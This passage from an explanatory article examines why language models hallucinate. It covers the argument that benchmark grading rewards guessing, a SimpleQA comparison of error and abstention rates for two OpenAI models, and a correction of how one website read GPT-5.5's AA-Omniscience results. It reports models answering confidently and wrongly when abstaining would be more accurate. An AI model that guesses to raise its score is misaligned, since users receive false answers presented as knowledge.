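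Some responses to the *Nature* paper have repeated the earlier confusion about inevitability. The website Live in the Future said the paper explained why a high hallucination rate was "structurally inevitable" in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two days after the paper appeared. The paper's argument about grading implies nearly the opposite, because if scoring rules encourage models to guess, people can change those rules.

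### Error and abstention rates

Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy alone can hide. In their summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared them on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. The newer model scores higher at any penalty above about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 4%. It is therefore the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is even slightly worse than no answer.

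Both scores are below zero, so a model that always abstained would score higher at this penalty. SimpleQA's designers chose questions that were difficult for earlier models, and neither model was told about a penalty, so these figures do not represent ordinary use. The comparison still shows that a model can make far fewer errors while giving almost as many correct answers.

Later models did not all become more cautious. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. This was the benchmark's highest recorded accuracy at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90%.

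The two figures are compatible because Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate only over the questions that a model does not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43% of all questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of these (about 38% of all questions) and abstained on the rest (about 5%). The website misleads readers when it describes a model that is wrong nearly nine times in ten outside its training data, because the benchmark does not separate questions by whether the training data contain the answer.

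With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5.5 would score about 19 per hundred questions, well above a model that always abstained. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score about −285 unless it abstained much more often. Whether it would abstain more often depends on how it responds when the question states the penalty, which a single set of answers cannot show.
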